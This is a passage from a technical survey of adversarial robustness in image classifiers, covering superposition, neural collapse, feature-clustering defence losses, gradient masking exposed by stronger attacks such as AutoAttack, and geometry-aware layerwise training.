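Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) got mixed results with a different measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" by how evenly the total activation is spread among the dictionary features. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, the count is only about 1.2. Their measure of superposition is this count divided by the number of neurons.

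Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, although it ought to if superposition caused vulnerability. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training in small networks could double the number of effective features on two-class tasks, but cut the number by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while deep layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, and that networks without it have to drop some.

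This may be compatible with the ImageNet result, because 1,000 classes are a lot for a ResNet18 to represent. The two measures also capture different things, and neither is a direct measure of overlap.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports similar evidence from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained two copies further on the same text, one of them adversarially. A sparse autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower on the robust copy, and 26% fewer dictionary features were active on the task of identifying which person a sentence refers to. As with ResNet18, the experiment changed robustness and observed the features, so it can't show how reducing superposition would affect robustness.

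### Primary cause or one cause among several

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they cannot measure its share in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and say that it isn't necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier of 3s and 7s supports the claim that it isn't necessary, because FGSM fooled the classifier almost every time even though it has no hidden layer to pack features into. The two positions are compatible, since superposition could still be the main cause in deep networks, but the evidence that it is comes almost entirely from toy models.

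The missing experiment would change superposition throughout a large network while keeping its data, size and clean accuracy the same, then attack the network with something as strong as AutoAttack. Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this. Bereska and colleagues suggest trying architectures designed to limit superposition. Researchers would also need a better way to check that superposition had changed, because a sparse autoencoder's feature count depends on its dictionary size and training.

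## Neural collapse: tightly clustered features that still fail

When an ordinary image classifier is trained for long enough, the features of each class in its last hidden layer shrink almost to a point, and these points lie as far apart as they can. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) named this neural collapse. The classes take up the same kind of arrangement as features in the toy models of superposition, where three features that share a plane spread out into a triangle. PGD still fools collapsed networks on nearly every image, so compact, well-separated features are not enough to make a network robust.

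### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They kept training after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, when the loss could still fall. Four trends appeared in this late phase.

In the formulas below, C is the number of classes and μ_c is the average of the features φ(x) over the training images of class c. The centred class mean μ̄_c is μ_c minus the average of all the class means. The last layer computes the logit of class c as w_c · φ(x) + b_c.

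1. The features of each class shrink to their mean. For every training image x of class c,

$$\varphi(x) \to \mu_c.$$

2. The centred class means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle:

$$\|\bar\mu_c\| - \|\bar\mu_{c'}\| \to 0, \qquad \cos(\bar\mu_c, \bar\mu_{c'}) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

3. The weights of the last layer line up with the class means:

$$\frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|} - \frac{\bar\mu_c}{\|\bar\mu_c\|} \to 0.$$

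4. The network comes to choose whichever class has the nearest mean:

$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot \varphi(x) + b_c) \;\to\; \arg\min_c \|\varphi(x) - \mu_c\|.$$

The shape in the second property is a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. The centred class means sum to zero, and this fixes the angle between them. If each of the C means has length 1 and each pair has cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q, which is zero only if q = −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4°, and no ten vectors can all be farther apart than that.

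### The original case for robustness

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse makes networks more robust, and gave two theoretical reasons. The first is a theorem that assumes each feature vector is its class mean plus a little random noise, equally strong in every direction, and that the means have a limited length. Under these assumptions, no arrangement of the means gives a lower error rate than the simplex as the noise shrinks. The second reason is that the last layer of a collapsed network responds equally strongly to every direction between the class means, so it amplifies noise equally along all of them.

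Both arguments concern perturbations to features, not to pixels. If ten class means have length 1, the feature margin m is half the distance between two of them, or about 0.75. But none of the four properties limits the Lipschitz constant L, so the guaranteed input margin m/L can still be very small.

They also measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They ran it on 100 test images for each of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture. Between the first epoch (pass through the training data) with zero training error and the last epoch, the size of the perturbation needed grew by a median of 0.025 times the length of the image vector. The mean increase was 0.245, so a few combinations must account for most of it. This is modest evidence that collapse caused the increase, because much else changes during those epochs.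 DeepFool can also miss smaller perturbations.

### What an attack does to the clusters

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked collapsed networks and examined where the features moved. They trained a VGG and a ResNet18, two standard convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, then altered the training images with random noise or with ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

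The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255, so its typical ℓ2 length equaled the maximum the attack's budget allows. The noise left the simplex almost intact. PGD reduced accuracy to zero, and when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class, the features neither clustered nor formed a simplex.

Much of the structure came back when they grouped the attacked images by the class the network now assigned. Each group's mean pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class, though the lengths varied. They call this "cluster leaping". The attack did not have to move the features so far, because a feature vector halfway between two class means, about 48° from each, is already on the boundary between those classes.

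The third property may explain part of this. Once a wrong class t has overtaken the true class y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is close to w_t − w_y. In a collapsed network, this vector points from the true class's mean to the wrong class's mean, so further PGD steps tend to push the features in that direction.

Su and colleagues also ran a targeted attack that moved the images in each class to the next class in the list, which kept the groups equal in size. It succeeded on every image. The means of the attacked groups again formed the angles of a regular simplex, closely aligned with the clean one. But the means differed in length, and the features were more spread around them. Results on CIFAR-100 and on ten ImageNet classes followed the same pattern. Incomplete clustering can't explain these failures, because the attacks were on the training images, where collapse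 is nearly complete.

### Same features, different margins

Any classifier can be given perfectly collapsed features without changing its robustness. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) describes a construction that adds layers to a trained network to turn its answer into a list with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class. The new last-layer features take only C different values, one per class, and form a regular simplex after centring. This collapse holds for every possible input, not just the training images. Because each input keeps its old label, the input margins and adversarial examples stay the same. Hui and colleagues use the construction to discuss test accuracy, but it applies equally to robustness.

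The input margin can also shrink while the clean features stay the same. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, proves this with four points in a unit square. Two points of one class have a horizontal coordinate of 0.25, and two points of the other class are at 0.75. A simple feature map puts the decision boundary at 0.5, 0.25 away from every point. Alqithami then adds a narrow spike to the map just to the right of each point, tall enough to reverse the sign of the feature that decides the class. The spikes are zero at the four points, so the features, logits and loss there do not change. But if each spike peaks 0.001 from its point, a shift of 0.001 changes the label. The spikes can be arbitrarily narrow, so measurements of clean features alone cannot guarantee a minimum input margin.

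In the tanh example, L rose as the clusters tightened and the input margin stayed the same. Here the clusters stay the same, and L rises as the margin shrinks. Measurements on clean images don't reveal the rise in either case.

A practical test in the same paper gave a similar result. Alqithami trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a penalty on the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter in two of the later layers. The penalty raised clean accuracy from 71.5% to 73.4%, but accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was close to zero both without the penalty (0.010%) and with it (0.003%).

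This is a limited test of tight clustering. In later runs with the same penalty, the scatter ratio on validation images fell from about 4.0 to 1.6, so features still varied more within classes than between them. In addition, nearly all networks without adversarial training score close to zero at 8/255, so a small gain in robustness from the penalty could have shown up only at a smaller perturbation budget.

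### Robust networks, with and without collapse

Su and colleagues also trained networks adversarially until the networks classified every training image correctly, both clean and attacked. They compared these with networks trained by TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimizes the loss on clean images plus a penalty for predictions that change under attack.

| Training method | Features of clean training images | Features of attacked training images |
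|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Regular simplex | No simplex when grouped by true class; most lie near the mean of a wrong class |
| Adversarial | Regular simplex | The same simplex, with looser clusters |
| TRADES | No simplex | No simplex |

The networks in the first two rows have the same feature geometry on clean images, yet one kind misclassifies every attacked training image and the other misclassifies none. Compact, separated features on clean images are therefore not sufficient for robustness. The adversarially trained networks differ in that an attack does not move their features far from the correct class mean. This nearly restates robustness, since a collapsed network picks the class with the nearest mean.

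The third row suggests that collapse isn't necessary either. TRADES drove both parts of its loss close to zero, but the measures of collapse stayed about ten times as large as under adversarial training, on both clean and attacked images. A TRADES network's features must still be separable, because its last layer is linear and could not otherwise tell the classes apart. So the result shows that near-perfect clusters and equal angles aren't needed, though some separation between classes may still be.

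Recent defences take opposite approaches to the simplex. *3D-ANC* (2025) pushes class means towards equal angles to protect classifiers of 3D point clouds (sets of points that trace the surface of an object). *CCAR* (2026) tries to prevent the simplex, on the grounds that it spreads information across all the dimensions. *CCAR* instead confines the information to separate blocks of dimensions, and argues that the nearly empty regions left over absorb adversarial perturbations. Either arrangement could help if training also keeps small input changes from moving the features far, which the arrangement alone does not guarantee.

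Theories of why collapse happens have a similar gap. Many treat the features as free variables that training can set to any value. Su and colleagues point out that such a model can't deal with perturbations, since it contains no inputs to perturb. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) does model the network. It proves that, for certain deep networks, the solutions with the lowest regularised training loss are approximately collapsed, and more closely so as depth increases. But that loss doesn't account for attacked images.

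### Collapse is weak on new images

Papyan and colleagues defined collapse on training images, but a defence has to work on new ones. Hui and colleagues distinguish two ways collapse could extend to new images. In the strong version, the network maps every new image to the point for its correct class. This is unrealistic because it would have to hold for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would classify new ones as well as any classifier could. In the weak version, the network maps every new image to one of the C points, but possibly the wrong one.

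They trained three kinds of network on five datasets, and the scatter of test features within each class never came close to zero. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed neither version of test collapse. As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test clusters became tighter and the training clusters looser, at least when training stopped at the same loss.

Su and colleagues confirmed that collapse is weak on test images and found it even weaker in robust networks. Under attack, those networks classified fewer than 40% of test images correctly. The matching simplices of adversarial training therefore appear mostly on images that the network has memorised, and the robustness that carries over to new images exists without collapse.

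Collapse also seems unnecessary for ordinary accuracy on new images. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) used a penalty to push networks away from the simplex, and a geometric measure that tracks generalisation stayed stable.

Tight clustering can even do harm if the features are reused for another task. Hui and colleagues consider a network trained only to separate two groups of five classes, such as animals and objects. If its features collapsed completely, each group would become a single point, and no classifier built on those features could correctly identify more than 20% of images from the ten original classes. In their experiments, networks that had collapsed more on such a two-group task were less accurate after further training on the finer classes.

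### Early layers resist attacks aimed at the last one

As collapse develops through a network, clusters become tighter from layer to layer. Su and colleagues used this to find where an attack takes effect. For each layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they built a classifier that assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean in that layer's feature space. They tested these classifiers on adversarial examples that had reduced the whole network's accuracy to zero.

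The classifiers built on early layers were still right about 40% of the time on both training and test images, compared with 10% for guessing. Attacked images also clustered about as much as clean ones in those layers. The perturbation seems to change the early features little and then grow through the later layers until it changes the predicted class.

This does not make the early layers robust in the usual sense, because the attack was aimed at the final output. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found the same effect in a deeper network. When an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, its intermediate features still looked mostly like those of a dog. But an attack aimed at an early layer did fool that layer.

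They built a defence from this effect by combining the predictions of many layers and feeding the network several resolutions of each image at once. Without adversarial training, the defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to the best adversarially trained networks of the time. A few months later, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that gradient masking had inflated the result and that the defence was not highly robust.

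Other evidence suggests that the vulnerability starts in the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, retrained different parts of VGG and ResNet networks on adversarial data and found that retraining only the later layers was not enough to make a network robust. They also found that attacked images produce early features that differ statistically from those of clean images, and that later layers can't classify these features consistently. This is compatible with the 40% figure if the early layers pass on a distortion that is too small to mislead a crude nearest-mean classifier most of the time, but large enough for the later layers to amplify.

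## Two losses that cluster features, and what stronger attacks found

In neural collapse, ordinary training clusters each class's features tightly and separates the classes as a by-product. In 2019, two groups designed loss functions to do this as a defence. Both reported that, without adversarial training, their networks correctly classified about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under white-box PGD, compared with almost none for ordinary networks. Stronger attacks later reduced the accuracy of both defences to below 1%.

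### Prototype conformity loss

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed adversarial examples mainly on how close different classes lie in feature space. Their prototype conformity loss gives each of the k classes a trainable point in feature space, called its prototype. For an image with features f and true class y, the loss is

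$$\|f - w_y\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\Big(\|f - w_j\| + \|w_y - w_j\|\Big),$$

where w_j is the prototype of class j. The first term pulls the features towards the prototype of their own class. The others push the features, and that prototype, away from the prototypes of other classes.

Suppose an image's features lie exactly on their prototype and every other prototype is 10 away. The loss is then 0 − (10 + 10), or −20. Doubling every feature and prototype lowers it to −40, so enlarging the features reduces the loss, as separating them better does. Like any change of scale, doubling doesn't affect the guaranteed input margin m/L.

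Mustafa and colleagues added this loss to cross-entropy after the third and fourth groups of layers in a 110-layer ResNet, and at the fully connected layer that follows. They trained with cross-entropy alone for 200 epochs, then with both losses for another 300. Accuracy under PGD was 13.6% with the new loss at only the last of these three points, 20.7% at the last two and 27.2% at all three. Applying it only to the network's first layer gave no robustness and cut clean accuracy to 74.3%.

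### What the guarantee assumes

The defence comes with a geometric argument. The features an image can have under all allowed perturbations form a region of feature space. If the regions of images from different classes do not overlap, the attacker cannot turn one class into another. Proposition 2 of the paper guarantees robustness if the closest two samples of different classes are more than 2λ apart, where λ is the distance from the centre of such a region to its outer edge.

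This works only if the centre is the features of the unaltered image, which makes λ the farthest that an allowed perturbation can move those features. That distance is at most Lε, so the condition holds whenever the samples are more than 2Lε apart. This is the same m/L guarantee, with the feature margin m equal to half the distance between the classes.

The loss increases the distance between clean features but contains no term for λ. In the earlier tanh example, the raw inputs of the two classes were 0.1 apart. With a budget of 0.06, 2λ is 0.12, so the condition fails. After the tanh, the classes are almost 2 apart, but the same perturbation can move the feature of an input at 0.05 by 1.76, so 2λ is about 3.52 and the condition still fails.

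### The published results and the checks for masking

On CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. They generated the transfer attacks using a VGG-19, an ordinary 19-layer network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | PGD transferred from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.01% | 29.1% |
| Prototype conformity loss | 90.45% | 67.7% | 27.2% | 76.4% |
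| The same, with adversarial training | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 88.8% |

They checked for four of the five warning signs of gradient masking listed by Athalye and colleagues, leaving out random search. Iterated attacks beat one-step attacks, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and accuracy fell as the budget grew, eventually to zero. They also ran an adaptive attack, designed for this defence, that included the prototype term in the loss it maximised. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 27.2% to 27.1% without adversarial training and from 46.7% to 44.8% with it.

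The PGD attack was weak, however. It took ten steps, each one tenth of the budget, ε, so it could change each pixel value by at most ε in total, while the allowed range is 2ε wide. From a random starting point, about half of the pixel values could not have reached the end of the range that the attacker wanted, even if every step had gone in the right direction.

Adversarial training also raised clean accuracy here, when it usually lowers it. That could be another sign of weak attacks, this time during training.

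### Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Earlier theoretical work had suggested that learning a robust classifier takes many more images than learning an ordinary one. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to pack the features of existing images more densely instead of collecting more, so that each point in feature space would have enough training examples nearby.

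They argue that ordinary cross-entropy works against this. It depends only on the differences between logits, so a network can keep lowering it by pushing features outwards, where they spread thinly. Their replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, is simply

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\varphi(x) - \mu^*_y\|^2.$$

The centres μ* stay fixed throughout training, so the network cannot lower this loss by scaling up its features. In the main experiments all the centres have length 10, and Pang and colleagues place them so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. For ten classes, this arrangement is the regular simplex of neural collapse.

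Pang and colleagues define sample density as the number of training points in a small region of feature space divided by the region's volume. Near a feature with loss c, they show that it is proportional to

$$\frac{N_y\, p_y(c)}{c^{(d-1)/2}},$$

where N_y is the number of training images in the class, p_y(c) describes how common that loss value is among them, and d is the dimension of the feature space. If d is 65, halving c multiplies the density by 2³², or about 4 billion, as long as the numerator stays the same.

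This density probably cannot replace more data. As in the tanh example, the features of a class can crowd together without making the network more robust. The theoretical result also concerned the number of training examples, which no feature map can increase.

The reported results were nevertheless good. A 32-layer ResNet trained with the MMC loss had a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Under untargeted 50-step PGD at 8/255, its accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for a network trained with cross-entropy. With randomly placed centres it was 18.4%, which Pang and colleagues take as evidence that density helps by itself.

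They also tested adaptive attacks. The untargeted version pushed an image's features away from the centre of the true class, and the targeted version pulled them towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. Another attack, a black-box one, estimated gradients from the network's outputs. Accuracy under it fell from 57% to 37% as they raised the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 8,192. They concluded that gradient masking was not responsible for the robustness because this accuracy approached the white-box figures, but two attacks can also give similar results when both are too weak.

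In one of their own tests, an attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation fooled their network with perturbations of average length only 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the cross-entropy network and 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. This suggests that the decision boundary was still very close to the inputs, though it doesn't prove that the network fails at 8/255 in ℓ∞, because the two norms allow different changes.

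### What stronger attacks found

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they tested released networks from both groups at 8/255. They also ran PGD for 100 steps with five restarts, varying the attack's step size and the loss it maximised. The "logit margin" below is the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit, so it is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake.

| Test | Prototype conformity | MMC | MMC with adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues |
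|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.16% | 93.52% | 80.89% | 87.14% |
| Published robust accuracy | 32.32% | 31.4% | 55.0% | 47.04% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, steps of ε/10 | 17.04% | 85.72% | 56.02% | 44.93% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, steps of 2ε | 4.39% | 85.67% | 56.22% | 46.46% |
| PGD, logit margin, steps of ε/10 | 18.27% | 1.88% | 44.40% | 45.98% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% | 35.82% | 49.73% | 53.10% |
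| Full AutoAttack | 0.28% | 0.00% | 43.48% | 44.04% |

The prototype conformity network differs from both of those in the earlier table in clean accuracy and published robust accuracy, so it is not exactly the same as either. Croce and Hein do not say whether it was trained on adversarial examples. The MMC network without adversarial training has 110 layers.

Single attacks from the ensemble were enough to break both defences. APGD with the targeted logit ratio reduced the prototype conformity network's accuracy to 1.13%, and FAB reduced it to 0.71%. Each attack reduced the MMC network's accuracy to 0.00%.

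The two defences had weakened PGD in different ways. With the MMC network, the problem was the attack's loss. No step size helped while the attack used cross-entropy, but switching to the logit margin cut accuracy from 85.72% to 1.88%.

For the prototype conformity network, switching the loss barely changed accuracy, but longer steps cut it from 17.04% to 4.39%. A step of 2ε can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Croce and Hein suspect that when such steps work best, the defence has made the loss surface too irregular for small steps to climb, and that PGD succeeds by acting more like a random search. The accuracy of the network from Mądry's group stayed between 44.93% and 46.46% in all three PGD tests.

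### How confident outputs hide the gradient

The MMC result follows from the formula for the cross-entropy gradient. If zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives it, then

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

Every term has a factor that is either a wrong class's probability or 1 minus the true class's probability. When a network is almost certain of the true class, these factors are all close to zero, even if a tiny change to the image could sharply change the logits.

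The MMC loss makes networks extremely certain. Ten centres of length 10 in a regular simplex are about 14.9 apart, so the squared distance between any two is about 222. If each logit is minus the squared distance to a centre, an image whose features are exactly at the correct centre has a logit of 0 for its own class and about −222 for every other. Each wrong class then gets a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores these probabilities as exactly 0 and the true class's as exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, as in the earlier example of logits multiplied by 1,000.

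Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this pattern when they attacked the same defence. The highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. They first divided the logits by a large constant to bring the probabilities back into a range the computer can represent, but this lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

They then dropped cross-entropy and minimised the distance to a wrong class's centre,

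$$\|\varphi(x') - \mu^*_t\|^2,$$

for each wrong class t in turn. With respect to the features, this has a gradient of 2(φ(x′) − μ*_t), which at the start has a length of about 30 instead of zero. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation had no adaptive attacks, but the published paper does report some. Its targeted attack uses the same distance as theirs, apart from a factor of ½. But that attack aimed at one chosen class, and an image that is hard to move towards "truck" may be easy to move towards "cat". Trying every wrong class may account for much of the difference between the two results.

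The untargeted attack had a different flaw. It moved features away from the correct centre but not necessarily towards a wrong one. If features move perpendicular to all the centres, the correct one remains the closest, so the attack's loss can keep rising without changing the predicted label.

### Why surviving a transfer attack proves little

Transfer attacks don't use the defended network's gradients, but they are a limited check for masking because their results depend heavily on how well the substitute network matches the target. Mustafa and colleagues reported 88.8% accuracy against adversarial examples from VGG-19 and concluded that black-box attacks posed a negligible threat. In the same tests, an undefended network scored 29.1% against transfer attacks but only 0.01% against white-box PGD.

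Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 71.7% when Mustafa and colleagues made the adversarial examples on a better substitute, an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group. Changing a network's loss function can change which input directions it is sensitive to, so perturbations made on an ordinary network may miss those directions. The defended network can still be just as easy to fool along them.

Black-box attacks that query the defended network are much more informative than transfer attacks. Square Attack reduced the prototype conformity network's accuracy to 33.91%, far below any of the transfer results.

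Even this would not have exposed the masking under Mustafa and colleagues' check, which looks for black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, because the published white-box accuracy of 32.32% was slightly lower. Comparing two attacks can reveal masking only if at least one of them comes close to finding the adversarial examples that exist. For the MMC network, the check would have revealed masking if the white-box attack was cross-entropy PGD, which left 85.72% accuracy, but not if it was one of the adaptive attacks that Pang and colleagues used.

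### Adding a clustering term to adversarial training

These failures do not rule out a smaller role for clustering. Adversarial training limits how far an attack can move an image's features, which neither loss does by itself. If that movement is limited, a wider gap between classes could add some robustness.

The adversarially trained MMC network gives little support for this. It was robust, but its robust accuracy of 43.48% was 11.5 points below the published figure and slightly below the 44.04% of the network from Mądry's group. That comparison is a little unfair to MMC, because the Mądry group's network is much wider. A more similar network, an 18-layer ResNet with ordinary adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of 43.21% in the same evaluation. Its clean accuracy was 83.34%, compared with 80.89% for the MMC network.

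Even with adversarial training, the MMC loss also still made networks look somewhat more robust than they were. The adversarially trained MMC network had 57.07% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, nearly 14 points above its AutoAttack score, while the gap for the network from Mądry's group was less than one point. In Pang and colleagues' own PGD tests, MMC had gained only 1.1 points over cross-entropy when both networks were trained on untargeted attacks (55.0% against 53.9%). Such a small gain is little evidence of greater robustness when the attack overestimates robustness by more than ten points.

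Masking can also weaken adversarial training. The network learns from the adversarial examples that the training attack finds, so if a new loss hides the gradient from that attack, the network trains on examples that are hardly adversarial. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training in this way were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Croce and Hein's tables show a more favourable result for Mao and colleagues, who combined adversarial training with metric learning. Metric learning trains a network on distances between features. Their network had an accuracy of 47.41% under AutoAttack and 86.21% on clean images. A network with the same architecture from Mądry's group scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. The gain of 3.4 points therefore holds under a strong attack, but the two groups trained their networks separately, and other differences could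 explain part of it. TRADES, which has no clustering term, reached 53.08% with the same architecture and almost the same perturbation budget. Penalising changes in the prediction under attack therefore seems to have helped more than arranging the features.

Researchers keep proposing clustering losses, and some still test them with weak attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Nayyem and Rakin, 2024) combines two losses that group images of the same class and separate different classes, and reports better accuracy on CIFAR-100 under FGSM. A gain under FGSM is weak evidence, since the prototype conformity loss also raised accuracy under FGSM, from 21.4% to 67.7%.

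Newer designs usually build adversarial examples into the clustering. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) uses one trainable vector per class both as the centre of its cluster and as its weights in the last layer, and trains on clean and attacked images in separate branches. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) deals with datasets in which a few classes have most of the images and crowd the rare classes together. It adds a penalty to adversarial training,

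$$\|W^\top W - \alpha I - \beta \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\|_F^2,$$

where the columns of W are the last layer's weights for each class, I is the identity matrix and **11**ᵀ is a matrix of ones. The penalty is zero when all the weight vectors have the same length and every pair forms the same angle. For ten vectors of length 1 in a regular simplex, α is 10/9 and β is −1/9. The paper argues that wider angles give a larger robust margin, but the penalty leaves it to adversarial training to limit how far an attack can move the features.

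Testing has improved as well. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) uses the standard AutoAttack at 8/255 alongside three weaker attacks, and summarises clean and robust accuracy by their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is very low. For the prototype conformity network, the arithmetic mean of clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy is about 45%, but the harmonic mean is about 0.6%.

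The clearest recent test of a clustering term by itself comes from a special case. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, study dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images per class. Their contrastive loss for an image x is

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{a \in P} \log \frac{\exp(s(x,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b \in A}\exp(s(x,b)/\tau)},$$

where s is the cosine similarity between two images' features and τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. The set P contains the attacked version of x and the other images of its class, both clean and attacked. The set A contains all of these and the images of other classes. The loss therefore separates the classes, but it also pulls an image's attacked features towards its clean ones, which directly opposes the movement that Mustafa and colleagues' loss ignored.

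With ten synthetic CIFAR-10 images per class, adding this loss raised average accuracy under attack from 24.81% to 26.04%. Starting training with the most vulnerable images raised it to 26.73% alone and to 28.41% when combined with the loss. On three other datasets, the contrastive loss alone added between 0.67 and 1.58 percentage points.

These gains may not carry over to full-size training sets or larger perturbations, since the main experiments used a budget of only 2/255. The averages also include weak attacks such as FGSM, and the paper uses "AutoAttack" to mean a later method, Adaptive Auto Attack, rather than Croce and Hein's ensemble. It is also unclear whether separating the classes produced the improvement. The contrastive loss replaces a term that matched only the average clean and attacked features of each class, so some of the gain may come from matching each image to its own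 attacked version.

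## Geometry-aware layerwise training

The clustering losses that failed under stronger attacks drove the features of each class towards a point. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, aim for looser clusters. They train a network one layer at a time and keep the ratio of between-class to within-class distance in each layer only slightly above one. They report that this "geometry-aware learning" makes networks more robust than ordinary training does, with similar clean accuracy and no adversarial training. But in the main text they test only FGSM and random noise, so the networks may still fail under a stronger attack.

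### How the training works

Ordinary training computes one loss at the network's output and sends its gradient back through every layer. Geometry-aware learning gives each hidden layer a loss of its own:

1. Attach a temporary linear read-out to the first hidden layer. It has one random weight vector per class, and these weights never change.
2. Train the first layer's weights on the local loss, then freeze them and discard the read-out.
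3. Repeat this for each later layer, using the frozen features of the layer before it as input.
4. Train a final read-out on the last hidden layer's features.

The local loss is

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right| + \beta\,\text{CE},$$

where d_F measures the squared distance between features of different classes, d_B measures the same within classes, and α is the target ratio. CE is the cross-entropy of the temporary read-out's predictions, and β sets its weight.

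Because the read-out is frozen, the layer has to adapt its features to it, but small shifts are enough. In a layer of 1,000 units, the difference between two random read-out vectors has a length of about √2,000, or 45, so a shift of 0.22 along that direction changes the gap between the two logits by 10. The random vectors are also nearly perpendicular, which may be why the class means end up roughly perpendicular too.

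### What a ratio slightly above one means

The paper is inconsistent about whether d_F and d_B are sums or means. The loss formula sums squared distances over all pairs of images, the text below it describes the distances as means, and the theoretical analysis divides by the number of pairs.

Suppose the features lie on a line, with class A at 0 and 1 and class B at 1.5 and 2.5. The four squared distances between the classes are 2.25, 6.25, 0.25 and 2.25, with a mean of 2.75. Within each class, the squared distance between the two points is 1. The ratio of means is 2.75, while the ratio of sums is 11/2, or 5.5.

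With ten equally common classes, between-class pairs outnumber within-class pairs by about nine to one, so the ratio of sums is about nine times the ratio of means. The ratio of means can hardly fall below one, as explained below, so the ratio of sums can hardly fall below nine. A target slightly above one would then be unreachable, so the ten-class experiments only make sense if the ratio uses means.

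Let V be the average squared distance of a feature vector from its class mean, and D² the average squared distance between two class means. For large batches with equal numbers of images per class,

$$\frac{d_F}{d_B} \approx 1 + \frac{D^2}{2V}.$$

The ratio is one when all the class means coincide. At 1.1, the target in the theoretical tests, D is about 0.45√V, so the class means are less than half as far apart as a typical feature vector is from its own class mean. Under neural collapse, V shrinks to zero and the ratio grows without limit. A target of 1.1 requires very little compactness or separation, although Ren and colleagues describe their method as promoting compact, well-separated classes.

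A network can still tell such classes apart if most of the spread lies in directions that don't move images toward another class. If the spread within each class is normally distributed and equal in all 1,000 directions, two class means are 14 standard deviations apart along the line that joins them. If the same total spread is divided equally among ten directions that include this line, the means are only 1.4 standard deviations apart, and a boundary halfway between them misclassifies about 24% of images. The ratio is the same in both cases, so the cross-entropy term has to separate the classes.

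The four points show the same thing. Sliding class B left to 0.775 and 1.775 lowers the ratio from 2.75 to 1.1 but makes the classes overlap. Leaving the points where they are on the line and shifting one member of each class by 1.66 in a perpendicular direction also lowers the ratio to 1.1, and the gap between the classes stays as wide as before.

### Why not push the classes as far apart as possible?

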